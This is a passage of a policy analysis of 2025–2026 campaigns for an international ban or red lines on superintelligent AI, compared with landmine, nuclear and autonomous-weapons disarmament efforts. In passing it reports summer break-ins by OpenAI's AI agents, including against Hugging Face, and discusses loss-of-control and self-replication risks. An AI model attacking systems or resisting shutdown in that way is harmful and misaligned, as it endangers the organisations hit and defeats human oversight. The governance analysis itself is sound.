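Campaigners often say the public is on their side. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI, rejected "fast-and-loose development" and wanted companies held accountable for harm. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, too small to account for such a large majority.

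The wording might explain some of it. The pollsters asked people to choose between pairs of opposing statements. Few people would choose fast, loosely controlled development over human control, and neither choice had any consequences for them. A respondent who agreed that humans should stay in charge could still oppose stopping a particular training run, particularly after hearing that China might carry on. The results are good evidence that the public supports oversight, but weaker evidence that it supports a halt.

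Guerreschi cites more dramatic polls, in which 63% of American voters think it likely that humans will lose control of AI, 53% think it at least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity, and 77% support a strong international AI treaty. He doesn't name the pollsters, describe the samples or give the full questions. Respondents could also take "strong" to mean anything from shared safety tests to MIRI's inspections, and people who support a treaty in general may disagree about its terms.

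The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. This is compatible with the figures Guerreschi cites. Someone can tell a pollster, after a few seconds' thought, that AI may well destroy humanity and still vote based on concerns about their job, which feel more immediate.

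Many Americans also seem more troubled by AI's environmental impact than campaigners for a halt might hope. A recent poll by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute found that 53% were "extremely" or "very" concerned about it, up from 41% a year earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that data centres have already brought Sanders and Bannon together. But a politician could answer anger about data centres by moving one to another county or making its operator pay for its electricity, without slowing AI.

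Sanders seems to understand this, and at the assembly he talked about tens of millions of lost jobs as well as loss of control. That probably attracts a larger audience, but ControlAI warns its campaigners that pressing governments on anything other than extinction lets them settle for half-measures. These polls also don't show that many people would vote against a member of Congress for opposing a ban.

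### The administration from September to December

Trump's government had become more worried about AI before the ban appeared. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was unusually good at hacking. Until then, officials had mostly dismissed the national security risks and tried to stop states from passing safety laws. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models.

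Trump himself sounded less worried. On 14 September, the day before the assembly, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). A week later he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also wanted to rename the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) contrasted his wish for acceleration with company heads' calls for a slowdown.

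Trump had described superintelligence as the prize in a race. For treaty advocates this was worse than indifference, because their case depends on persuading leaders that nobody can win such a race. Sanders attributed the president's attitude to a poor understanding of the issue and worry about the economic cost of a slowdown.

Trump's tone softened in the autumn. He announced a new task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, Reuters, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, then added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation"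 (*Trump warns against robust regulations*, Bloomberg, November 2026).

His government has acted more strictly than that last remark suggests. By early December the task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Bannon's guess that restrictions would come from the White House sooner than from Congress has therefore been fairly accurate, although the White House has shown no interest in a ban.

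Executive action is fast and reaches the companies that matter most, but it is easy to reverse. A president who sees AI as a race with China could relax the rules if an American company seemed to be falling behind, which is when treaty advocates would most want the rules to stay in place.

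## Appeals at the United Nations

Treaty advocates need the United States and China to negotiate together, and both already belong to the United Nations, along with almost every other country. On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, used a high-level UN meeting to announce the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned the Security Council that people could lose control of AI.

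### Who signed the red-lines call

Three organisations launched the call: CeSIA in Paris, the policy non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025) listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as the first signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By 30 July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed over 300 people and over 90 organisations.

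The signatories have very different interests. PauseAI, Conjecture and Max Tegmark want to stop superintelligence, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, work for companies that are trying to build ever more capable systems. Several senior Chinese scientists and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed. None of the lawmaker campaigns has comparable support from both the American and the Chinese AI industry.

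### Ten examples instead of a list

The organisers leave the choice of prohibitions to scientists and diplomats, and they don't ask for a halt. The website gives ten examples of red lines but says that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines".

Six of the proposed bans concern how people use AI. Governments would forbid weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance and social scoring, systems that pose as human, and letting AI decide on nuclear launches. They would also forbid using AI to abuse or manipulate children, or to manipulate whole populations with superhuman persuasion. A country could adopt all six and still allow every frontier company to pursue superintelligence.

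The other four are about what AI systems can do, and they come closer to a halt. Two would stop companies from deploying models that help people make weapons of mass destruction or releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, though a company could still train such a model and use it privately.

Another example would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This could mean that a company may automate its AI research if a manager approves, or that nobody may build a system able to improve itself unprompted, even if it never does. The first reading would change very little at a company like Anthropic, while the second might stop much of its work.

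The last example would prohibit developing any system that people can't immediately shut down after losing control of it. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, this would amount to a ban on it. But a company that trusted its off switch would say its system was legal, and the example doesn't settle who would have to prove what.

The organisers describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", so the call's breadth is deliberate, but it also hides disagreements. Nobody can immediately shut down a model that strangers have downloaded, so a strict version of the last example might outlaw publishing powerful models. PauseAI would probably welcome that, but Z.ai, which has published models for anyone to download, probably wouldn't. Both could sign because the call doesn't commit them to either position.

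The breadth did get the organisers a hearing. They report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months. They also say the same six risk areas came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children.

This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. The call had already named several of these dangers, and people who attend a workshop on red lines have usually read the call. Agreeing that an area is dangerous is also much easier than agreeing on a specific limit. Every government objects to AI attacks on its power grid, but a treaty would have to specify how good at hacking a model can be before its developer must stop.

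MIRI's draft, by contrast, specified its limits to the nearest power of ten, but no government is known to have sponsored it either. Vagueness was therefore probably not the main obstacle for the red-lines campaign, though it did slow the campaign down. The organisers had given governments fifteen months to reach an agreement, and much of their work during the first half of that period went into finding out what the agreement might contain.

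### The route to the deadline

The call demands an agreement that is operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Even if completed on schedule, the steps that the organisers suggest on their website would only start negotiations by then. Governments would endorse an initial set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, then consult on a fuller list at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing governments would launch them.

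The New Delhi declaration contained no red lines. At the end of July the organisers still held to their deadline and pointed to two remaining opportunities, the September session of the General Assembly and France's presidency of the G7, which lasts until 31 December. Their account of progress includes workshops, a UNESCO working group and encouraging remarks by politicians, but no government that has adopted a list of red lines or offered to negotiate one.

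Some of the remarks may also be less encouraging than the organisers suggest. The organisers count JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but that is hard to reconcile with his speech at the Paris summit or with what his government told the Security Council in September.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for international peace, had already discussed AI at formal meetings that Britain convened in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025), and at a debate that South Korea held in September 2025. France convened the next meeting in September 2026, when it held the Council's rotating presidency, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs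 on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

The red-lines campaign may have helped bring about the meeting, but the summer's break-ins by AI agents are a simpler explanation for its timing. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, presents those break-ins and the growing calls for a slowdown as the background to the meeting.

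Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the most detail about what the speakers wanted. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked governments for common ways to measure models' abilities and risks, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities.

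In Xinhua's account, Altman did not propose that anyone outside the company judge its evidence, so his condition resembles the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, speaking by video, asked countries to first make narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked them to build systems for evaluating frontier models and verifying one another's promises. His third request was that they adopt common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notify each other of incidents that matter for global security.

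The biological weapons ban is a red line in the organisers' sense, and any treaty on superintelligence would need verification. But Amodei wanted to verify what models can do, while MIRI's inspectors would mainly count chips and check training runs. A government could set up everything Amodei asked for without prohibiting anyone from training a more powerful model.

Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. He asked for compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what AI agents do. But he also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions, and wanted more open-source AI so that a few companies and countries would not control it. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American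 ones were more restricted. Delangue's experience is an argument against leaving defenders with weaker AI than attackers. A halt would have to address this problem, since it could not recall the models that attackers already have.

### Licences, standards and bans

Yoshua Bengio asked for more than the company heads did. He told the Council that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. In the published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he compares this requirement to the licensing of medicines, aircraft and nuclear power. He would also require liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to refuse cover to reckless companies or charge them more.

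Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He added that governments shouldn't count on them to do so.

He did not ask for a ban on superintelligence, although he had signed the 2025 statement that called for one. His licence could have much the same effect, because nobody would get permission to train a superintelligence without showing that it would be safe to train. A strict panel of experts would stop the most dangerous projects for years, but a lenient one might approve them after a few months of tests. The 2025 statement also requires strong public support before the ban ends, which a licensing panel would have no reason to consider.

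Common standards are a much smaller step. They would let Washington and Beijing describe a model's dangers in the same terms, which is useful, but someone would still have to decide which results should stop a project. Altman and Amodei reportedly asked mostly for measurement, testing and warning, though newspapers could fairly report that the heads of AI companies had begged the UN for controls.

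### How the governments answered

The United States refused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted allies to share in the benefits of American technology.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position on governance. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), he criticised the use of AI dominance to pursue "digital hegemony", called AI a shared asset for all humanity, and wanted companies to accept public regulation. But he also wanted more open-source cooperation. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report, describes him as giving equal weight to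 development and security.

China's support for international rules is somewhat encouraging for treaty advocates, but Fu did not offer a halt. More open-source AI would make a halt harder to enforce. American officials could also suspect that China favors global governance partly because the United States is ahead and would have more to give up. Supporting international rules will require relatively little of China as long as Washington rejects talks.

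Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, agreed with the company heads that governments couldn't leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to seek a single set of global standards through Britain's G20 presidency. This was consistent with the government's refusal two weeks earlier to support Sobel's bill. Britain wanted companies to develop advanced AI safely and openly, and did not ask them to stop.

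Barrot went further than Miliband in saying that AI's capabilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, this condition could require a slowdown, because Britain's AI Security Institute warned two months later that AI was on course to break it. Barrot asked for common rules and a global mechanism under the UN, but did not say what should happen to a company that was moving too fast.

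Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each country to set its own controls. Liberia's ambassador thought the Council shouldn't wait for a disaster to organise a defence, and warned against both too much regulation and too little. Of the five permanent members, France, Britain and China favoured some kind of common rules, while the United States and Russia resisted global controls. The published accounts don't mention any of the five proposing a ban on superintelligence.

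### What leaders said that week

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The rise shows how quickly governments have started paying attention, but not how many want limits, because a speech asking for a fair share of AI's benefits counts the same as one asking for a treaty.

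António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and growing inequality. In his farewell address to world leaders, he called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Finland's, Alexander Stubb, pressed for stronger controls. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, worried that AI would soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Donald Trump rejected international control altogether.

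On 21 September a group of 22 governments, with Finland and Norway in the lead, declared that people must keep control of AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the week, called the wave of concern inspiring but said it had to lead to practical measures. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, made four demands of every country:

- licences that oblige companies to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable, before development and again before release
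- liability for companies, with criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI
- exclusion from the national market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements

Aguirre's list has much in common with Bengio's speech, but it adds an outright halt. In the week when the UN paid more attention to AI than ever before, one of the leading groups behind the call to prohibit superintelligence asked national governments to pass domestic laws. The list does not mention a treaty.

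This makes some sense, because a country doesn't need American permission or an AI industry to close its own market. But OpenAI would lose much less from Norway alone than from the whole European Union, so the threat works best when many countries make it together. If they carried it out, their own citizens and businesses would also lose the services.

### What the UN could do about superintelligence

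The UN's bodies have very different powers.

| Body | What it can do | What it could do about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommend action by majority vote, with two-thirds needed on important questions | Endorse a ban, or open negotiations on a treaty |
| Security Council | Bind every member with nine votes out of fifteen, unless a permanent member vetoes | Order all countries to enforce a halt |
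| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess the evidence | Report on whether anyone could control such a system |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments together to talk | Help them to agree on terms |

The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so a majority there could call for a ban over its objection. But the resolution would only be a recommendation, and any treaty that followed would bind only the countries that joined. The red-lines organisers cite the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that middle powers and campaigners can create binding law without the great powers. They are right that this is possible, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise not bind the leading AI powers.

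In principle, the Security Council could close the gap, because the UN Charter obliges all members to carry out its decisions. The Council can also impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a threat to peace. France argued in September that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. France didn't need American support to hold the meeting, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural questions, but a ban could pass only if the United States voted for it or abstained.

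Judging by the positions governments took in September, the United States would veto a ban, and Russia might too. Even if a ban passed, the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves for breaking it, although the Council could punish a country without a veto, such as Canada, for secretly training a superintelligence.

The Council would be far more useful after an American–Chinese agreement than in reaching one. In 2004 all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1540, which ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It applied at once, even to countries that had never signed the relevant treaties. If Washington and Beijing ever accepted something like MIRI's limits, a similar resolution could extend them to the rest of the world without years of ratifications.

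The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue can't order anyone to do anything. The panel is useful mainly because governments may find it easier to accept bad news from a body they created than from a campaign group or a company. In September the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The Dialogue gives countries without AI companies a place to be heard.

The UN's slowness is another difficulty. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observed after the 2025 debate that the UN designed many of its procedures in the era of telegrams. If a limit on training took three years to negotiate, it could be out of date before it took effect, because developers would need much less computing by then.

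Meanwhile, the United States was willing to discuss some of these problems with China directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before Xi Jinping's visit that the two countries had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation was calling the result a narrow deal on AI incidents. Such a deal meets one of Amodei's requests and resembles the early steps of MIRI's gradual route, but it excludes every other country and doesn't limit what either side can build.

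### Weeks before the deadline

The Security Council returned to AI on 24 November to discuss its role in war. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes a meeting about drones, AI that helps to choose targets, and disinformation, at which Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future". Governments find it easier to discuss weapons that already kill people than a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. That month they also agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

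Autonomous weapons are one of the organisers' ten examples of red lines, so this is movement towards one. But those talks had been going on for 13 years and would probably have continued without the campaign. Several other examples had official support before the campaign began. All 193 members of UNESCO backed a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

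The declaration by 22 countries in September looks closest to the joint statement the organisers hoped for. According to Aguirre's summary, the governments agreed that AI must stay under human control, a principle Altman also endorsed at the Council two days later. But the organisers wanted willing governments to go further and launch negotiations on specific prohibitions.

An agreement with working enforcement by 31 December now looks out of reach, because the United States rejects new global governance of AI and Russia wants each country to set its own controls. A resolution or ministerial statement that only opened negotiations would be much easier to achieve, since neither needs American consent. The organisers could reasonably call that progress, but it would fall well short of what they asked governments to do by the end of the year.

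## What earlier disarmament campaigns achieved

Long before anyone campaigned against superintelligence, opponents of landmines and nuclear weapons wrote draft treaties, collected lawmakers' pledges and took their case to the UN. In the 1980s, Americans who feared nuclear war held huge rallies and won local votes. Some of these campaigns produced treaties, but it is less clear how much they changed the behavior of countries that had the weapons.

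### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on or touches it, sometimes decades after the war has ended. Six non-profits founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first tried to restrict mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. By 1996 those talks had produced only modest limits, because the countries that used mines most refused to accept more.

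That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed a conference of 50 countries in Ottawa by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), small and middle powers worked with the campaigners and deliberately went around the UN's consensus rule. Negotiators agreed on a text in September 1997, and 122 countries signed it that December. The treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, less than two and a half years after Axworthy's invitation.

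The landmine treaty bound many countries that had the weapon. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), 36 former producers had joined, and 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, finds that the bans on landmines and cluster bombs spread quickly even though the United States, Russia and China opposed them.

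The ban also seems to have influenced some of the countries that refused to join. Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that it created a social standard strong enough to change the behaviour of major military powers, including the United States. American practice mostly fits this argument. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used mines only once in the decades after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new mines and paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

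A sceptic can explain much of this without the treaty, since governments may mainly have given up a weapon they could do without. The United States stopped exporting mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Mines were also of limited use to a modern army. In 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines".

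The treaty also did not restrain everyone who still wanted mines. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has laid them every year since at least 1999. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. Armed groups are a large part of the problem because they make their own mines and don't sign treaties. In 2024, improvised mines caused more casualties than factory-made ones.

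Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, and the treaty required only six months' notice. Ukraine, which can't legally withdraw during a war, said it had suspended the treaty, though the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

It is not clear that these countries needed mines again. In 2024 the armed forces of Latvia and Estonia had either advised against leaving the treaty or seen no need to, and in 2022 Finland's had said that mines were not a critical capability. Their governments wanted the option anyway. An essay in 19FortyFive, by someone who played a small part in the treaty, calls the agreement a gamble that wars between major powers were over. That gamble looked worst for the five countries that left, since each lies close to Russia, which is heavily armed and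 outside the treaty.

The American restraint was fragile too. In late 2024 President Biden's government sent mines to Ukraine, a decision that the Stimson Center's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* blames for the treaty's deterioration. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets American commanders use mines anywhere in the world. Because the United States had never joined the treaty, it could do this without announcing a withdrawal or waiting out a notice period.

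Still, 162 countries remain in the treaty, and most have kept to it. But military powers learned from the experience, and a later campaign can't count on surprising them as Axworthy did. According to *Changing History*, a study of arms control since the landmine ban, sceptical states used their political and economic resources to weaken later agreements, such as those on cluster bombs and the arms trade.

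### Nuclear abolition

Three groups of lawyers, engineers and scientists published a Model Nuclear Weapons Convention in April 1997, a few months before governments agreed on the landmine ban. Like MIRI's draft, it was long and specific. It would have required nuclear-armed countries to take their weapons off alert and dismantle them in phases over about fifteen years, while a new agency inspected their sites. It would also have protected people who reported violations.

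This private draft got further than any draft AI treaty has so far. Costa Rica submitted it to the UN that November and, with Malaysia, submitted a revised version in 2007. In 2008 the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, called it a good starting point for negotiations. But the nuclear-armed countries never agreed to negotiate, so its inspections and timetables never took effect.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, eventually came to favour a short treaty that countries without nuclear weapons could adopt by themselves. In July 2017, after talks under a Costa Rican chair, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It took effect in January 2021, almost 24 years after the model convention.

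The ban treaty leaves out most of the elaborate detail in the 1997 draft. Its text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires members to later choose an authority to verify the elimination of nuclear weapons. This was sensible because no participant in the talks had any weapons to inspect. But if a nuclear-armed country ever wants to join, much of the work attempted in the 1997 draft will have to begin again.

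ICAN also recruited more than a thousand lawmakers to its parliamentary pledge, which commits them to work to get their own country to sign and ratify the ban. Many of them are in countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. The pledge is much more specific than ControlAI's British statement.

In Australia, such support achieved little once Labor was in office. Many Labor MPs signed the pledge, and in 2018 Anthony Albanese persuaded the party's conference to commit a future Labor government to joining the treaty. Albanese became prime minister in 2022, but Australia still hasn't joined. In the Netherlands, a petition and pressure from parliament made the government attend the 2017 talks. It was the only NATO member to attend, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. Lawmakers in both countries affected what the government said or which talks it attended, but not its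 defence policy.

By December 2026, 101 countries had joined or begun joining the nuclear weapons ban treaty, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed countries was among them. NATO's members, Japan and South Korea have also stayed out.

There is no sign that the ban treaty has removed a single warhead. Global Issues' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) reports that countries are modernising their arsenals and the total number of weapons is growing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026. In May, members of the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does commit five nuclear powers to pursue disarmament, failed for the third review in a row to agree on a final document. Governments at that meeting seldom acknowledged the ban treaty,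 according to Inter Press Service (2026).

The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 today. But nearly all of that reduction came from decisions in Washington and Moscow, and most of it happened before the treaty banning nuclear weapons existed.

Supporters expect the ban to work more slowly. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* summarises their argument that the ban closes a gap in international law, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't expressly outlaw nuclear weapons, and that it can make governments rely on them less. After only a few years, it is too early to rule this out. But although the mine ban, which supporters might take as a model, changed American behaviour, mines mattered far less to the United States than nuclear weapons do.

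So far the nuclear ban treaty's clearest results concern aid to past victims, which members can provide without the nuclear powers. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in early December 2026, members agreed on help for communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

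### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Both countries would stop at the same time, and each could check on the other. The proposal was closer than either ban to what AI treaty advocates want, because it depended on two rival powers halting. The campaigners also lived in one of those countries and could vote there.

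The movement grew quickly. Voters in western Massachusetts backed a freeze in November 1980, the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, and that autumn freeze measures won in nine of the ten states that voted on them. On 4 May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

The resolution called on the president to negotiate but could not make him, and amendments had already weakened it. Later in May the House voted to fund the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have stopped, with support from dozens of members who had just voted for the freeze. That October the Senate rejected a similar freeze measure. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Polls had shown for years that most Americans also supported one, but evidently few of them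 chose a president on that basis.

The freeze never happened, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in November 1983. Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty, which bound both countries to eliminate a whole class of weapons. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, though these were only a small part of their arsenals. Historians disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

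Lawrence Wittner gives the campaigns a great deal of credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), arguing that protests in America and Europe pushed Reagan away from loose talk about fighting a nuclear war and towards arms control. Jeffrey Knopf similarly argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that public pressure helped bring a reluctant administration into negotiations. The timing offers some support, since Reagan first proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, weeks after hundreds of thousands of people had marched in Bonn. But some American officials liked the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse it.

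Other historians focus on Reagan himself. In *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), Paul Lettow traces Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons to long before the freeze movement. Beth Fischer's *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) dates his change of policy to January 1984 and attributes it to frightening events the previous autumn, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for war.

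A harsher view is that the movement would have prevented the treaty if it had succeeded. The Soviet Union had its missiles in place by 1983, so a freeze then would have left the United States with no new missiles to trade away. Gorbachev's concessions also mattered a great deal, and American voters had no influence over his rise to power. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) does find that Western scientists and doctors who opposed the arms race influenced Soviet policy, but through personal contacts rather than rallies.

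The movement probably did more to bring about negotiations, and to change how Reagan spoke about them, than to shape the final treaty. That would still be a considerable achievement for a campaign that began with a few local votes. But Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons, and the movement's success also depended on an unexpected new leader in Moscow.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, when most such weapons did not yet exist, and hoped to ban them before armies came to depend on them. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined that ban, but few generals had thought they needed the lasers.

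Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, also under the CCW, the forum that landmine campaigners had given up on in 1996. It still worked by consensus, and thirteen years of talks followed. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for additional talks in New York, a sign that most governments wanted faster progress.

A decision came in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, describes an all-night session that ended just before five in the morning. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

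The CCW's 128 members agreed to work out some kind of agreement on autonomous weapons over the next two years, but left open whether it would bind anyone. They could not agree to negotiate a legally binding ban, as Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). One diplomat who favoured new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

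Governments have arguably moved from discussing the problem to drafting rules, but the drafting also requires consensus, so any member that blocked a binding treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the reluctant countries are the ones that already have the technology. The talks have not restricted them so far.

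The supporters of binding rules could do what Axworthy did and write a treaty elsewhere, since they are nearly as numerous as the 122 countries that signed the landmine ban in 1997. But the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, and they are among the countries whose weapons the treaty is meant to control. Campaigners have had to choose between a strong text without the military powers and a weak one with them, and after thirteen years there is still no treaty.

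| Campaign | How long it took | Did it bind the countries with the weapon? | Did their behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 5 years to a signed treaty | Many, but not the United States, Russia or China | Yes among members, and for a time in the United States |
| Nuclear abolition | 20 years from private draft to adopted treaty | None | No sign of it yet |
| Nuclear freeze | 7 years to the INF Treaty | Both superpowers, though not to a freeze | Yes, but historians dispute the movement's part in it |
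| Autonomous weapons | 13 years to an agreement to draft rules | Not yet | No sign of it yet |

### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

The landmine ban did some good every time a country joined. In March 2026 Croatia declared that it had cleared its last known minefield, which makes Croatians safer whatever Russia does. But if MIRI is right about the danger of superintelligence, a Canadian ban would not make Canadians any safer from an American superintelligence.

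A ban without the leading developers might still help a little, for instance by denying them customers, staff or parts for their chips. It might also influence them indirectly, as Bower argues the mine ban influenced the United States. Such influence is probably the best hope the landmine case offers a coalition of middle powers. But the restraint Bower describes was incomplete. *Norms Without the Great Powers*, a review of his book in E-International Relations, notes his warning that some countries outside the treaty have tried to use other legal frameworks to narrow the norm.

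Partial restraint is worthwhile with landmines, because an army that uses them once in twenty years does far less harm than one that uses them in every war. But a single exception could defeat a ban on superintelligence. Withdrawal from an AI treaty would be more dangerous for the same reason. Poland could leave the mine ban on six months' notice without much greater risk to most other members, but an AI power that left a treaty to finish a superintelligence might endanger every country that stayed in.

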